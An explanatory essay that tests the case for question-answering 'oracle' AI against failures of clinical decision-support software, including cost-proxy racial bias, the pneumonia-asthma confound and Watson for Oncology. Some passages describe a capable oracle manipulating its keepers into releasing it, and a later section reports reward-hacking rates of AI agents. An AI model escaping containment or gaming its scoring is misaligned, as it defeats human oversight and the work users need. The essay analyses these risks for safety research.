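# What failures of deployed decision-support systems show about the safety of AI that only answers questions

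## Advisory systems and AI that only answers questions

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, ranking or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use it to warn nurses that a patient may be getting worse. Courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and insurers use it to estimate how much care a customer will need. Much of it is simpler, and *Step 6*, a US Food and Drug Administration guide for software developers, lists warnings about interacting drugs, notices of duplicate tests and reminders for preventive care.

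In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI, usually imagined as very capable, that affects the world only by answering questions. The idea appeals to people who fear what a powerful AI might do, because an oracle would leave all other action to people.

Decision-support systems and oracles differ enormously in ability, but the output of both affects the world only through a person. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, cites Bostrom's example of the pocket calculator as an existing narrow oracle. One reader added search engines and decision-support systems to the list and proposed studying how they fail. The reader conceded that this evidence ignores the leap to superintelligence, but thought it might be "better than nothing". Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and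 Oracle AI*, use the term "domain-specific oracle" for the narrow kind and give algebra software as their example.

### The oracle proposal

Bostrom first suggested the word "oracle", according to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place. In the main early analysis, *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no strong reason to think that human intelligence is a ceiling. They argued that an AI far above that level would have great power to steer the future by its own goals, which might be flawed. Fixing those goals had proved harder than expected, and confining the AI to answering questions looked like a narrower problem.

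In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) describe an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, as running on a single machine that its operators can reset and getting background information through a read-only module. Sarma and Hay list other controls that researchers have proposed. Operators could allow only yes-or-no answers, run the oracle inside a simulated world, or reset it after every question so that it cannot persuade people gradually over many answers.

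Proposals for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, include many safeguards because it could still manipulate the people it talks to. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that a capable oracle could work out each person's weaknesses and find the arguments that would persuade them to release it. It could offer an end to poverty or disease, so even well-meaning keepers could be persuaded. They concluded that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous".

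LessWrong's entry describes a deeper objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He argues that very few of the possible answers to a hard question are correct, so a system that reliably finds the correct ones must be searching for them, and a powerful search has something like a goal. More computing power would help the system reach that goal. In the extreme version of the argument, the oracle turns all the matter outside its box into computer hardware to answer a question better. If Yudkowsky is right, knowing that a system only answers questions tells us little about the process that produces the answers.

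The current form of the proposal, the non-agentic predictor, is largely a reply to this worry. It is a system trained to give accurate probabilities and not rewarded for what its answers cause. (An agent, by contrast, chooses actions to bring about outcomes.) *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a system under the name Scientist AI, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the predictor at its core. The predictor is trained on a fixed body of evidence, and nothing that happens after it answers feeds back into that training as a reward. The evidence is also carefully labeled. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's announcement that its product is safe enters the data as proof that the company made the announcement, and the predictor must estimate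 separately whether the product is safe.

Earlier work on oracles tried to contain a finished superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues want to train the AI while it is contained, so that it is unlikely ever to form preferences about the world, and they offer a formal argument that such training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor. The argument explicitly excludes misuse and harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They call a system honest if it does not shape its answers to get a result, so an honest answer can still be wrong. Today's advisory software has given many wrong answers without any scheming, so its record is relevant to the harms that the argument excludes.

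### The case for confinement

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, put the intuition in a sentence. Systems that only output recommendations have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", they wrote, whereas systems in direct control of, say, an industrial process can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct. Spelled out, the case for confinement needs three premises:

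1. Serious harm requires action.
2. An oracle cannot act.
3. A person will catch bad answers before acting on them.

If all three premises hold, the system can cause serious harm only through a person, and that person would stop it. Kenton and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2021. They argued that designers can misspecify a text-only system as easily as a robot, and that deceptive or manipulative text can then do damage of its own. Different failures of advice cast doubt on different premises.

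Serious harm can come from inaction, contrary to the claim that it requires action. Suppose a symptom checker tells someone having a heart attack to wait until morning. The patient comes to harm because nobody acts. This is under-triage, meaning advice to seek less urgent care than the case needs. Gaps in training data can easily cause it, since the software raises no alarm for an illness it cannot recognise.

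An oracle cannot act directly, but its answers can still affect the world. A forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) lists limited influence on the world among the main safety benefits of question-answering systems, but warns that this influence may be less limited than people naively expect. One proposed fix is the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded in training only when nobody reads its answer. If an institution requires staff to carry out every recommendation, the software effectively controls the outcome.

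The safety of these systems depends mostly on the person who is supposed to catch bad answers, and most kinds of failure weaken that check. To catch an error, a reader has to notice it, have time to think about it, and be willing to overrule the machine. A badly specified question makes the error hard to notice, because the answer may be correct for a different question. The format of the exchange can also remove clues. A bare score comes without reasons, as does a reply from a low-bandwidth oracle, a design in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that can only choose from a short list of permitted answers. Readers who overtrust a system, meaning they rely on its advice more than its accuracy warrants, may follow bad advice even when every clue is on the screen.

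US law contains a version of this premise. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's guidance on the exemption. Software must meet four criteria to qualify, one of which is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it. The guidance, as transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), also requires that the software not "replace or direct" the professional's judgment.

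The examples show where the agency expects human review to fail. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble for a doctor to consider. If the same tool predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, the FDA still oversees it. According to the FDA's guide for developers, software meant for patients or their carers cannot use the exemption. So Congress and the agency accept a human check in place of device regulation only where the reader has professional training, can see the reasons for the advice and has time to consider them. A member of the public who asks a chatbot about chest pain meets none of those conditions.

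Defenders of oracles can fairly reply that "serious harm" in the original debate meant catastrophe, and no misread risk score has ever caused one. Hospital cases cannot refute a claim about catastrophe, but they can show how well human checking works when the people are trained, the questions are familiar and the software has no motive to mislead. If checking often fails under those conditions, it is a weak safeguard against a system that could argue better than the people overseeing it.

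### From question to outcome

Advice can go wrong at any step between being produced and being acted on. For example, a hospital might want software to tell the night staff which patients need a doctor.

| Step | On the imaginary ward | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who will get worse tonight? | The designers predict transfers to intensive care, which also depend on free beds |
| Training data | Five years of the hospital's records | The records include almost no pregnant patients |
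| Answer | "Risk: 30%" | The true risk is 60% |
| Reading | A nurse sees the number on a screen | The nurse takes 30% to mean "probably fine" |
| Decision | The nurse calls a doctor or does not | A ward rule discourages calls below 50% |
| Outcome | The patient declines or recovers | A warning brings a doctor, the patient recovers, and the records show a false alarm |

This path starts with the intended question, which is what the user needs to know to decide well. It is easy to lose sight of that question before anyone trains a model. The last step can also introduce errors. If the hospital later retrains its software on those records, the successful rescue will count as evidence that the patient was never in danger.

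To help locate the fault in any case of failed advice, we can ask which single change would have prevented the harm if every other step had stayed the same. Suppose the nurse saw 30%, called nobody, and the patient died. If the correct figure of 60% would have prompted a call, then a better answer would have saved the patient. But suppose the alarms had been false all week and the nurse had stopped responding to them. Then the correct figure would have changed nothing, and neither would a more intelligent machine that produced the same figure. The test matters for oracles because greater capability prevents only the failures that a better answer would have prevented.

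The test cannot always single out one remedy, because sometimes either of two changes would have prevented the failure, such as a correct number or a ward rule to call at 25%. The choice between them then depends on cost and on how many other failures each would prevent. The test also relies on a judgment about something that did not happen, so the best evidence comes from someone who actually made the change, such as an experimenter who changed the screen but not the model.

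### Three measures of accuracy

We need a measure of how good the answers are before we can say that the answer was at fault. Three common measures can give very different results for the same software. Suppose the ward has ten patients, two of whom will get worse overnight. The table gives the software's probability for each patient, followed by the output of a second version that halves every number.

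| Patient | What happens | First version | Halved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gets worse | 60% | 30% |
| B | Gets worse | 30% | 15% |
| C and D | Stay well | 40% each | 20% each |
| E to J | Stay well | 5% each | 2.5% each |

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who will have an outcome above those who will not. The usual measure is the AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who gets worse has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who stays well. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two patients, A and B, get worse and eight stay well, there are 16 such pairs. A ranks above all eight of the well patients, while B ranks above six of them and below the other two, C and D. The model therefore orders 14 of the 16 pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.875.

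Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The first version's ten probabilities add up to 200%, so it predicts two declines, and two happen. (Full calibration asks for more. Among many patients with a stated risk of 30%, about 30 in every 100 should get worse, and ten patients are too few to check that.)

The software's sensitivity is the share it flags of the people who will have the outcome, and it depends on where the hospital sets the alarm. With the alarm at 50%, the first version flags only A, one of the two patients who will have the outcome, so its sensitivity is 50%. With the alarm at 25%, it flags A, B, C and D. Its sensitivity rises to 100%, but two of the four alarms are false.

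The halved version ranks the patients in the same order, so its AUC is still 0.875. Its calibration is poor, because it predicts one decline where two happen. With the alarm threshold at 50%, it flags nobody on this ward, so its sensitivity is zero. A seller could still truthfully advertise its AUC.

### Grades of evidence

Reports of failed advice vary in what they establish. Some describe a person who followed the advice, or held back because of it, and suffered an injury or loss that investigators can trace to it. Such a case proves that the human check failed at least once. These cases seldom show how often bad advice causes harm, because they come to light through lawsuits, inquiries and newspapers, and nobody counts the times the same bad advice did no damage.

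In other reports, auditors compare a deployed system's outputs with what happened to real people and find errors. These reports often give an error rate, sometimes based on many thousands of cases. They may not show whether anyone was harmed, since staff may have ignored the bad advice.

The remaining evidence consists of errors found only in tests, where researchers feed a system invented patients or ask volunteers to make staged decisions. This is the weakest evidence that harm occurs, because a volunteer reading about a fictional patient risks nothing and might take more care with a real one. But in a test, researchers can change one step and keep the others fixed. They can therefore identify the cause of a potential harm before anyone suffers it, whereas the cause of a documented death may remain in dispute.

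All three grades are biased because, as a participant in the reading group on Bostrom's book said, "everything looks bad if you just measure the failures". People deciding without software also make mistakes, so a hospital choosing whether to buy a warning system should compare it with the same staff working unaided. That comparison doesn't settle the case for confinement, which depends on people catching the bad answers, because a system can save lives on balance while most of its bad answers get through.

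## Answering a different question from the one that was meant

AUC, calibration and sensitivity all compare a system's answers with a recorded outcome, but none measures whether that outcome was the right one to predict. A system can do well on all three and still mislead its users by accurately answering a question they did not mean to ask.

Designers make this mistake in two main ways. They may predict a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. For example, a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients might predict medical bills because it keeps good records of them. Designers may also predict what happens under existing practice when the user needs to know what would happen under a different choice. A doctor considering sending a patient home needs to know the risk at home. Software trained on past patients, most of whom stayed in hospital, instead estimates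 the risk under the care those patients received, even if it predicts the outcome the doctor cares about rather than a proxy.

### Cost in place of illness

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which offer patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use software to decide whom to consider for them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the country each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had its inputs, its predictions and the quantity its makers had trained it to predict, which outside researchers rarely get to see. The study did not name the product or its developer, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major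 Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted.

The researchers followed insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The software scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the program. For patients above the 55th percentile, the system showed their doctor some background from their records and prompted the doctor to consider enrolling them.

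Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Diagnosis counts can understate illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia among Black patients at a given score. The researchers then simulated a fairer cutoff by replacing healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

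The software did not use race as an input. Its makers had trained it to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Given that gap, they wrote, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

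Suppose hypothetically that each chronic condition adds $2,000 in spending for people with easy access to care and $1,500 for people without it. A patient with three conditions and easy access costs $6,000, and so does a patient with four conditions and poor access. A perfect model of cost gives both patients the same score. More data or a better algorithm would not separate them, because the cost predictions are already correct. Within each group, sicker patients still cost more, so cost tracks illness well enough overall to look like a good proxy for it.

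The remedy was to change the label, the outcome a model learns to predict. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, each with a different label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
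| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the selected group nearly doubles from the first model to the last. A buyer might see little difference between the three models when comparing them on cost and illness, because the patients they select account for broadly similar amounts of both. The software's maker repeated the main analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the maker replaced the cost label with one that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They didn't change the inputs or the training process, so the experiment comes close to showing that the label caused the bias.

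Cost was an understandable choice, because the programs exist partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But the programs work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a manager who cared only about money would therefore have had reason to predict avoidable cost instead.

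The case also gives little support to the hope that people will catch bad answers. Doctors had a say in enrollment and could see information that the score left out, but this human step removed very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9%. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected who joined. An individual doctor had no easy way to notice the bias, because each score was a reasonable forecast of that patient's costs and the pattern appeared only when someone compared thousands of patients.

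Software can help with that comparison. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that picked out the least biased of the three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. Someone still has to think of the better label and record it. For some illnesses, such as sepsis, people cannot agree on a label, and definitions of who had the disease conflict.

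The health system wants to know which patients would benefit most from the program, and even a perfect measure of illness would not show that. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding out requires estimating the program's effect on each patient. Health systems avoid that harder problem by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most. The assumption may often hold, but a patient close to death can gain little from extra appointments.

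### Death rates under existing care

The best-known case of confusing a forecast with the effect of a choice comes from the mid-1990s, when a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, also safer. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method that gives each factor a weight.

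The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, remembers taking this to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals admitted them, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If hospitals had used the pattern to decide who could go home, they would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

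The team withheld the neural network from clinical use, so it harmed no patients. The researchers never saw the asthma pattern inside the network, but they were confident it was there because the rule-based model and the logistic regression had both learned it from the same data. They knew several ways to correct for asthma, but they chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy, because they worried about similar patterns they had not found. The case is evidence of an error caught in testing, though the error's cause is unusually clear.

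High accuracy on test data did not show that the model was safe, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients and the asthma pattern held for them too. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) explains that a model could be highly accurate on those patients and still badly underestimate the danger to an asthma patient who had not yet been treated. Caruana adds that the same prediction would have suited an insurer setting premiums. Insurers want to know how many customers will die given the care they will actually receive, and the model predicted this correctly.

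### Prediction and the effect of a choice

The insurer's question and the hospital's question look different when written as probabilities. Let Y be death, X everything the doctor knows about the patient, and T the treatment.

- P(Y given X) is the chance that a patient like this one dies, under whatever mix of treatments such patients usually get.
- P(Y given X, do(T)) is the chance that a patient like this one dies if someone gives them treatment T.

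The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It marks a treatment that someone imposes, rather than one an observer finds in the records.

The following numbers are invented. A hospital has seen 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without. Assume for now that chance alone decided which patients in each group went home.

| | Treated in hospital | Sent home | Everyone |
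|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 950 patients, 57 die (6%) | 50 patients, 15 die (30%) | 72 of 1,000 die (7.2%) |
| Without asthma | 400 patients, 16 die (4%) | 600 patients, 72 die (12%) | 88 of 1,000 die (8.8%) |

A model that ignores treatment learns the last column, which is P(Y given X). Each figure there is an average of the two treatments, weighted by how often doctors chose them:

- With asthma: 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 30% = 7.2%
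- Without asthma: 0.40 × 4% + 0.60 × 12% = 8.8%

Patients with asthma do worse than other patients when both are treated in hospital, and much worse when both are treated at home. Asthma appears to lower the average risk only because nearly all patients with asthma got the better treatment.

Now suppose the hospital has 1,000 beds for the next 2,000 patients and gives them to the group with the higher predicted risk. The patients without asthma get the beds, and 40 of them die. The patients with asthma go home, and 300 of them die, which makes 340 deaths in all. If the hospital had instead compared each group's risk of death at home, P(Y given X, do(home)), with its risk in hospital, P(Y given X, do(hospital)), it would have found that a bed lowers the risk by 24 percentage points for a patient with asthma and by 8 points for a patient without. Giving the beds to the patients with asthma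 would have led to 60 deaths in hospital and 120 at home, or 180 in all. Following the risk model's forecasts nearly doubled the deaths, even though the forecasts were perfectly calibrated for the old way of working.

The calculation relied on the assumption that chance decided who went home. At a second hospital with the same table, doctors might have sent home only the asthma patients with the mildest pneumonia. The 30% death rate would then underestimate an ordinary asthma patient's risk at home, which might be 50%. At a third, the 50 patients sent home might already have been dying of something else, and the ordinary risk might be 10%. All three hospitals have identical records, so nobody can tell them apart from the records alone.

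*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states the general result that, without causal assumptions, data about what happened cannot guarantee conclusions about what an intervention would do. This limit is in the data, so it applies to a superintelligence as much as to a hospital statistician. To reach such conclusions reliably, a system needs either an experiment or outside knowledge of how doctors made their choices.

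A randomised trial measures a treatment's effect most directly, but no ethics committee would let researchers send asthma patients home at random to see how many die. Researchers can instead adjust for every factor that affected both the treatment and the outcome (the confounders), but only if the records include all of them. In *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, a discussion of whether chatbots can make medical decisions, Weisenthal (2025) stresses that the data alone cannot confirm that they do. For instance, an analyst who overlooked patients' income might get the effect of a drug wrong without any sign of the error.

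### Treatment hidden in the data

The pneumonia project was decades ago, but the same confusion affects models in use now. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) call it a causal blind spot. They examine three ways developers deal with past treatment, none of which reliably gives the risk a doctor needs.

The simplest way for a model to answer the wrong question is to ignore treatment. Family doctors in Britain use a model called QRISK3 to help decide who should take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. It estimates a person's risk of heart disease and stroke over ten years. Its developers ignored that some people in their data began taking statins during those years, so it estimates the risk "under current care" rather than the risk without statins, which the doctor wants to know. A patient may therefore get a low score because similar people later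 took the drug that the doctor is now considering.

A risk model that includes treatment as an input can still mislead users about the effect of that treatment. PREDICT, a New Zealand model built from the records of more than 400,000 people, includes whether a person takes medicine for high blood pressure. For one example patient, a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medicine, it estimates a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If the user changes only the entry for medicine to "no", the estimate falls to 11%. This is probably because doctors prescribe the medicine to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, but a careless reader could conclude that she should stop taking it.

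Some developers build models to help doctors decide whether to start a treatment, but use data only from patients who received it. A review of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, found 58 studies, all restricted to people who had been on the machine. In 11, the stated main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO. But doctors had already judged those patients suitable, and other patients with the same recorded characteristics might do worse.

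An explicit warning may not prevent a misreading. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a study of more than 17 million British adults found a lower risk of death among smokers than among comparable non-smokers. Its statistical model adjusted for lung disease, which removed some of the harm that smoking causes from the estimate. The researchers warned readers not to treat the result as causal. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers at first treated it as causal anyway, and France came close to leaving smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

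Testing a model at another hospital does not reveal the problem either. *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk* (Gyimah, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) tests a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who are unlikely to die or need advanced breathing support. Asthma is among its inputs. Its AUC was 0.713 at the hospital system that developed it and 0.689 among 4,622 patients at a Boston hospital. Both sets of patients were receiving hospital care, so the model estimates risk under that care. That is the right quantity for selecting patients for clinical trials, the main use Gyimah and colleagues propose, but they also suggest that the model could guide bedside monitoring. A hospital that watched a patient less closely because of a low score would be assuming that the patient would do just as well with less attention, which neither set of records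 can show.

van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state the treatment conditions under which each prediction holds. They do not insist on a full estimate of a treatment's benefit every time. If a patient's risk without treatment is low enough, that number alone can justify leaving the patient untreated. But it has to be the risk without treatment, and they argue that larger datasets and more flexible algorithms will not supply it unless someone also reasons about causes.

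### Would readable models solve the problem?

The pneumonia team caught the asthma rule because one of its models was readable. Perhaps, then, designers should use only models that people can inspect. Caruana and colleagues tested this idea by returning to the old data, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and building what they call an intelligible model. It has the form

log-odds of death = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

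Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one factor, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ is a colored map showing the extra effect of two factors together. The prediction is the sum of these parts, so an expert can inspect each one. On this problem, making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. An expert could see the asthma effect and delete or redraw it.

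The new model also linked a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease to a lower risk of death, according to the 2015 paper. Caruana's 2017 account names chest pain and heart disease. As with asthma, the likely explanation is that these patients were already under medical care and probably got faster and more intensive treatment. Caruana believes that the neural network of the 1990s had learned these patterns too. The original team had found the network's probable asthma fault by reading the rules of a simpler model, but those rules did not include the other patterns, which went unnoticed for about twenty years.

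Being able to see a pattern in the model also helps only if someone recognises it as a problem. The asthma rule is strange enough for a layperson to question, but other parts of the model are harder to judge. Its curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not say whether the jumps reflect retirement, doctors treating very old patients differently, or an accident of the data. They warn readers not to interpret the curves causally.

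Once an expert finds a bad pattern, they need something to replace it with. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing such models, deletes the asthma effect so that the model gives patients with asthma an average risk. It calls the edit conservative, since their true risk is arguably above average. In the invented hospital, the average risk is 8% and the risk for an asthma patient at home is 30%, so the edited model would still dangerously underestimate the risk of sending that patient home. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* proposes adding the treatment as an input and retraining, and predicts that the new model will show that asthma raises the risk. That would work if treatments had been assigned at random. The New Zealand blood pressure model, which does include treatment, shows how this approach can fail when doctors choose who gets treated.

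Caruana argues that removing the asthma variable before training would not solve the problem either. Related facts in the record, such as wheezing, could carry some of the same information. Similarly, the health-cost software disadvantaged Black patients without using race.

Readable models offer even less protection against a bad proxy. A readable version of the health-cost software would show costs rising with diabetes, heart failure and previous hospital stays. Every curve would look sensible to a doctor, because all of these do raise costs. The fault is the choice of cost as the label, and an expert could study the curves for a long time without questioning that choice.

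AI can now do some of the inspection, even on models that people cannot read. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), GPT-4 described the pneumonia model's graphs and picked out surprising features. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a newer language model examined clinical models only by sending them made-up patients and reading the predictions. In 96% of blinded runs, it found flaws that the researchers had planted, though a script written for the purpose also found nearly all of them. The pneumonia team withheld its network mainly because it could not find out what else the network had learned, and that reason is weaker today.

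But finding an odd relationship is easier than knowing what it means. The audit also produced a list of unexpected relationships, and about one in nine held up when the researchers checked them in later patients. The asthma pattern would probably pass that check, because it is true of patients under existing care and will stay true as long as hospitals keep giving asthma patients intensive treatment.

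### If the system knew what was meant

A much more capable system might work out the intended question by itself. It could use knowledge of why hospitals admit people with asthma, infer that a doctor asking about "risk" is deciding whether to send someone home, and recognize that the hospital's death rates are not enough to make that decision. Such medical knowledge can supply some of the causal assumptions that records lack. A present-day language model can probably explain the asthma problem if asked, since its training text discusses the case. So capability does help with the understanding that the pneumonia models lacked.

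Whether the system would then give the intended answer depends on how its designers score it. Suppose they train it on the invented hospital's records with a standard penalty, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where death counts as 1 and survival as 0. For patients with asthma, the average penalty is 0.067 for a forecast of 7.2% and 0.119 for a forecast of 30%, the true risk at home. Training therefore pushes the system towards 7.2%, even if it could infer that the doctor needs the other number. Similarly, a highly capable version of the health-cost software would infer that cost is a poor measure of illness, but it would score worse whenever it changed its forecast of cost for that reason.

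Designers could explicitly ask for the risk at home, but they would need outcomes to score the answer against. Few hospitals have good data on patients they treated differently from normal. Weisenthal describes how this lack of data affects chatbots. Developers train them to imitate human text and then to produce answers that users like. They can easily test which answers users prefer, but nobody may experiment freely on patients to learn which treatments work. If the people whose preferences shaped a chatbot favored diet and exercise, its answers would tend to favor them over statins, regardless of how well statins work. Such a chatbot could fully understand a medical question and still have learned to give the answer that people prefer.

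A related gap in AI agents is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gave models coding tasks with an imperfect automatic checker. It measured separately whether a model considered the intended task and whether it predicted what the checker would accept. In one comparison, a small Llama 3 model was the best at predicting what the checker would accept, yet it cheated less often than the other models with similar training. A model's ability to exploit a score is therefore partly separate from whether it does so, and the paper suggests that safety training can suppress the cheating.

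Rates of cheating also vary widely. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited the scoring, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9% of cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares that figure with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning (training by reward). It treats the comparison as only suggestive and warns against inferring a general effect of model size. These are all older models working as agents, so the rates don't show how often a modern oracle would favor its score over its user's question. The zero rates do show that a capable model doesn't always cheat when the scoring allows it.

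However, a system trained on the wrong question can score well without cheating. The agents in these tests had to find and use a loophole, which gives an investigator something to detect. A pneumonia model gets the best possible score by accurately predicting deaths under existing care, so safety training that stopped every form of cheating would leave its forecast for asthma patients at 7.2%.

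## Cases that the training data did not cover

Even if a hospital has asked the right question and chosen the right outcome to predict, its software can give bad advice when the cases it was trained on differ from the cases it is used on. This difference is called distribution shift.

Let X again stand for the facts about a case and Y for the outcome. The probability of any combination of the two is P(X) × P(Y given X), and either factor can differ between training and use. P(X) differs when the software receives unfamiliar kinds of cases, such as pregnant patients on the imaginary ward. P(Y given X) differs when the same facts lead to a different outcome. For example, if a new drug makes a dangerous infection treatable, patients with that infection are at lower risk than past patients with the same symptoms were.

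Errors of this kind have three main sources, which call for different remedies.

| Source of error | On the imaginary ward | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative examples | The records include almost no pregnant patients | Collect the missing cases |
| A new setting | A cancer hospital buys software trained on the ward's records | Test it there and retrain it on local patients |
| Out-of-date information | Doctors have adopted a new drug since the training | Update the data |

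One product can suffer from all three, and curing one can bring on another. IBM ran into this problem with its best-known medical product.

### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM agreed in 2012 with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, to train the software, and later sold it around the world. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes two internal slide presentations that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, gave in the summer of 2017. Norden reported that doctors and customers had found many unsafe or incorrect recommendations, and he largely blamed the software's training.

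The software had learned from "synthetic" cases, which were patients the hospital's doctors had made up with help from IBM's engineers. One or two doctors for each type of cancer taught it which treatment to recommend. By July 2017 it had 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many it needed. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in 1,024 ways, so even 635 cases leave many combinations without an example.

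The software also reflected the preferences of the few doctors who trained it. Some of the hospital's recommendations differed from those of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a standard US source of treatment guidelines. Doctors in other countries complained that the advice often did not suit their patients.

In Norden's example of an unsafe recommendation, Watson suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a prominent warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients who are already bleeding seriously. Since this information was easy to find, the most likely fault is a gap in the training examples. If none of the made-up lung cancer patients was bleeding, Watson could not have learned the exception from them. A hand-written rule blocking the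 drug for such patients would have prevented the error without any new examples.

Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation came up while IBM was testing the system, and that no real patient received it. (A summary by Advisory Board, *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals*, applies this reply to all the unsafe advice in the documents, but STAT reported it only for the lung cancer case.) STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the slides. The bleeding case is therefore an error found in testing.

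IBM defended the product, saying it had released 11 updates in the past year, some of which added national guidelines. Healthcare Dive quotes IBM as saying that Watson had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients.

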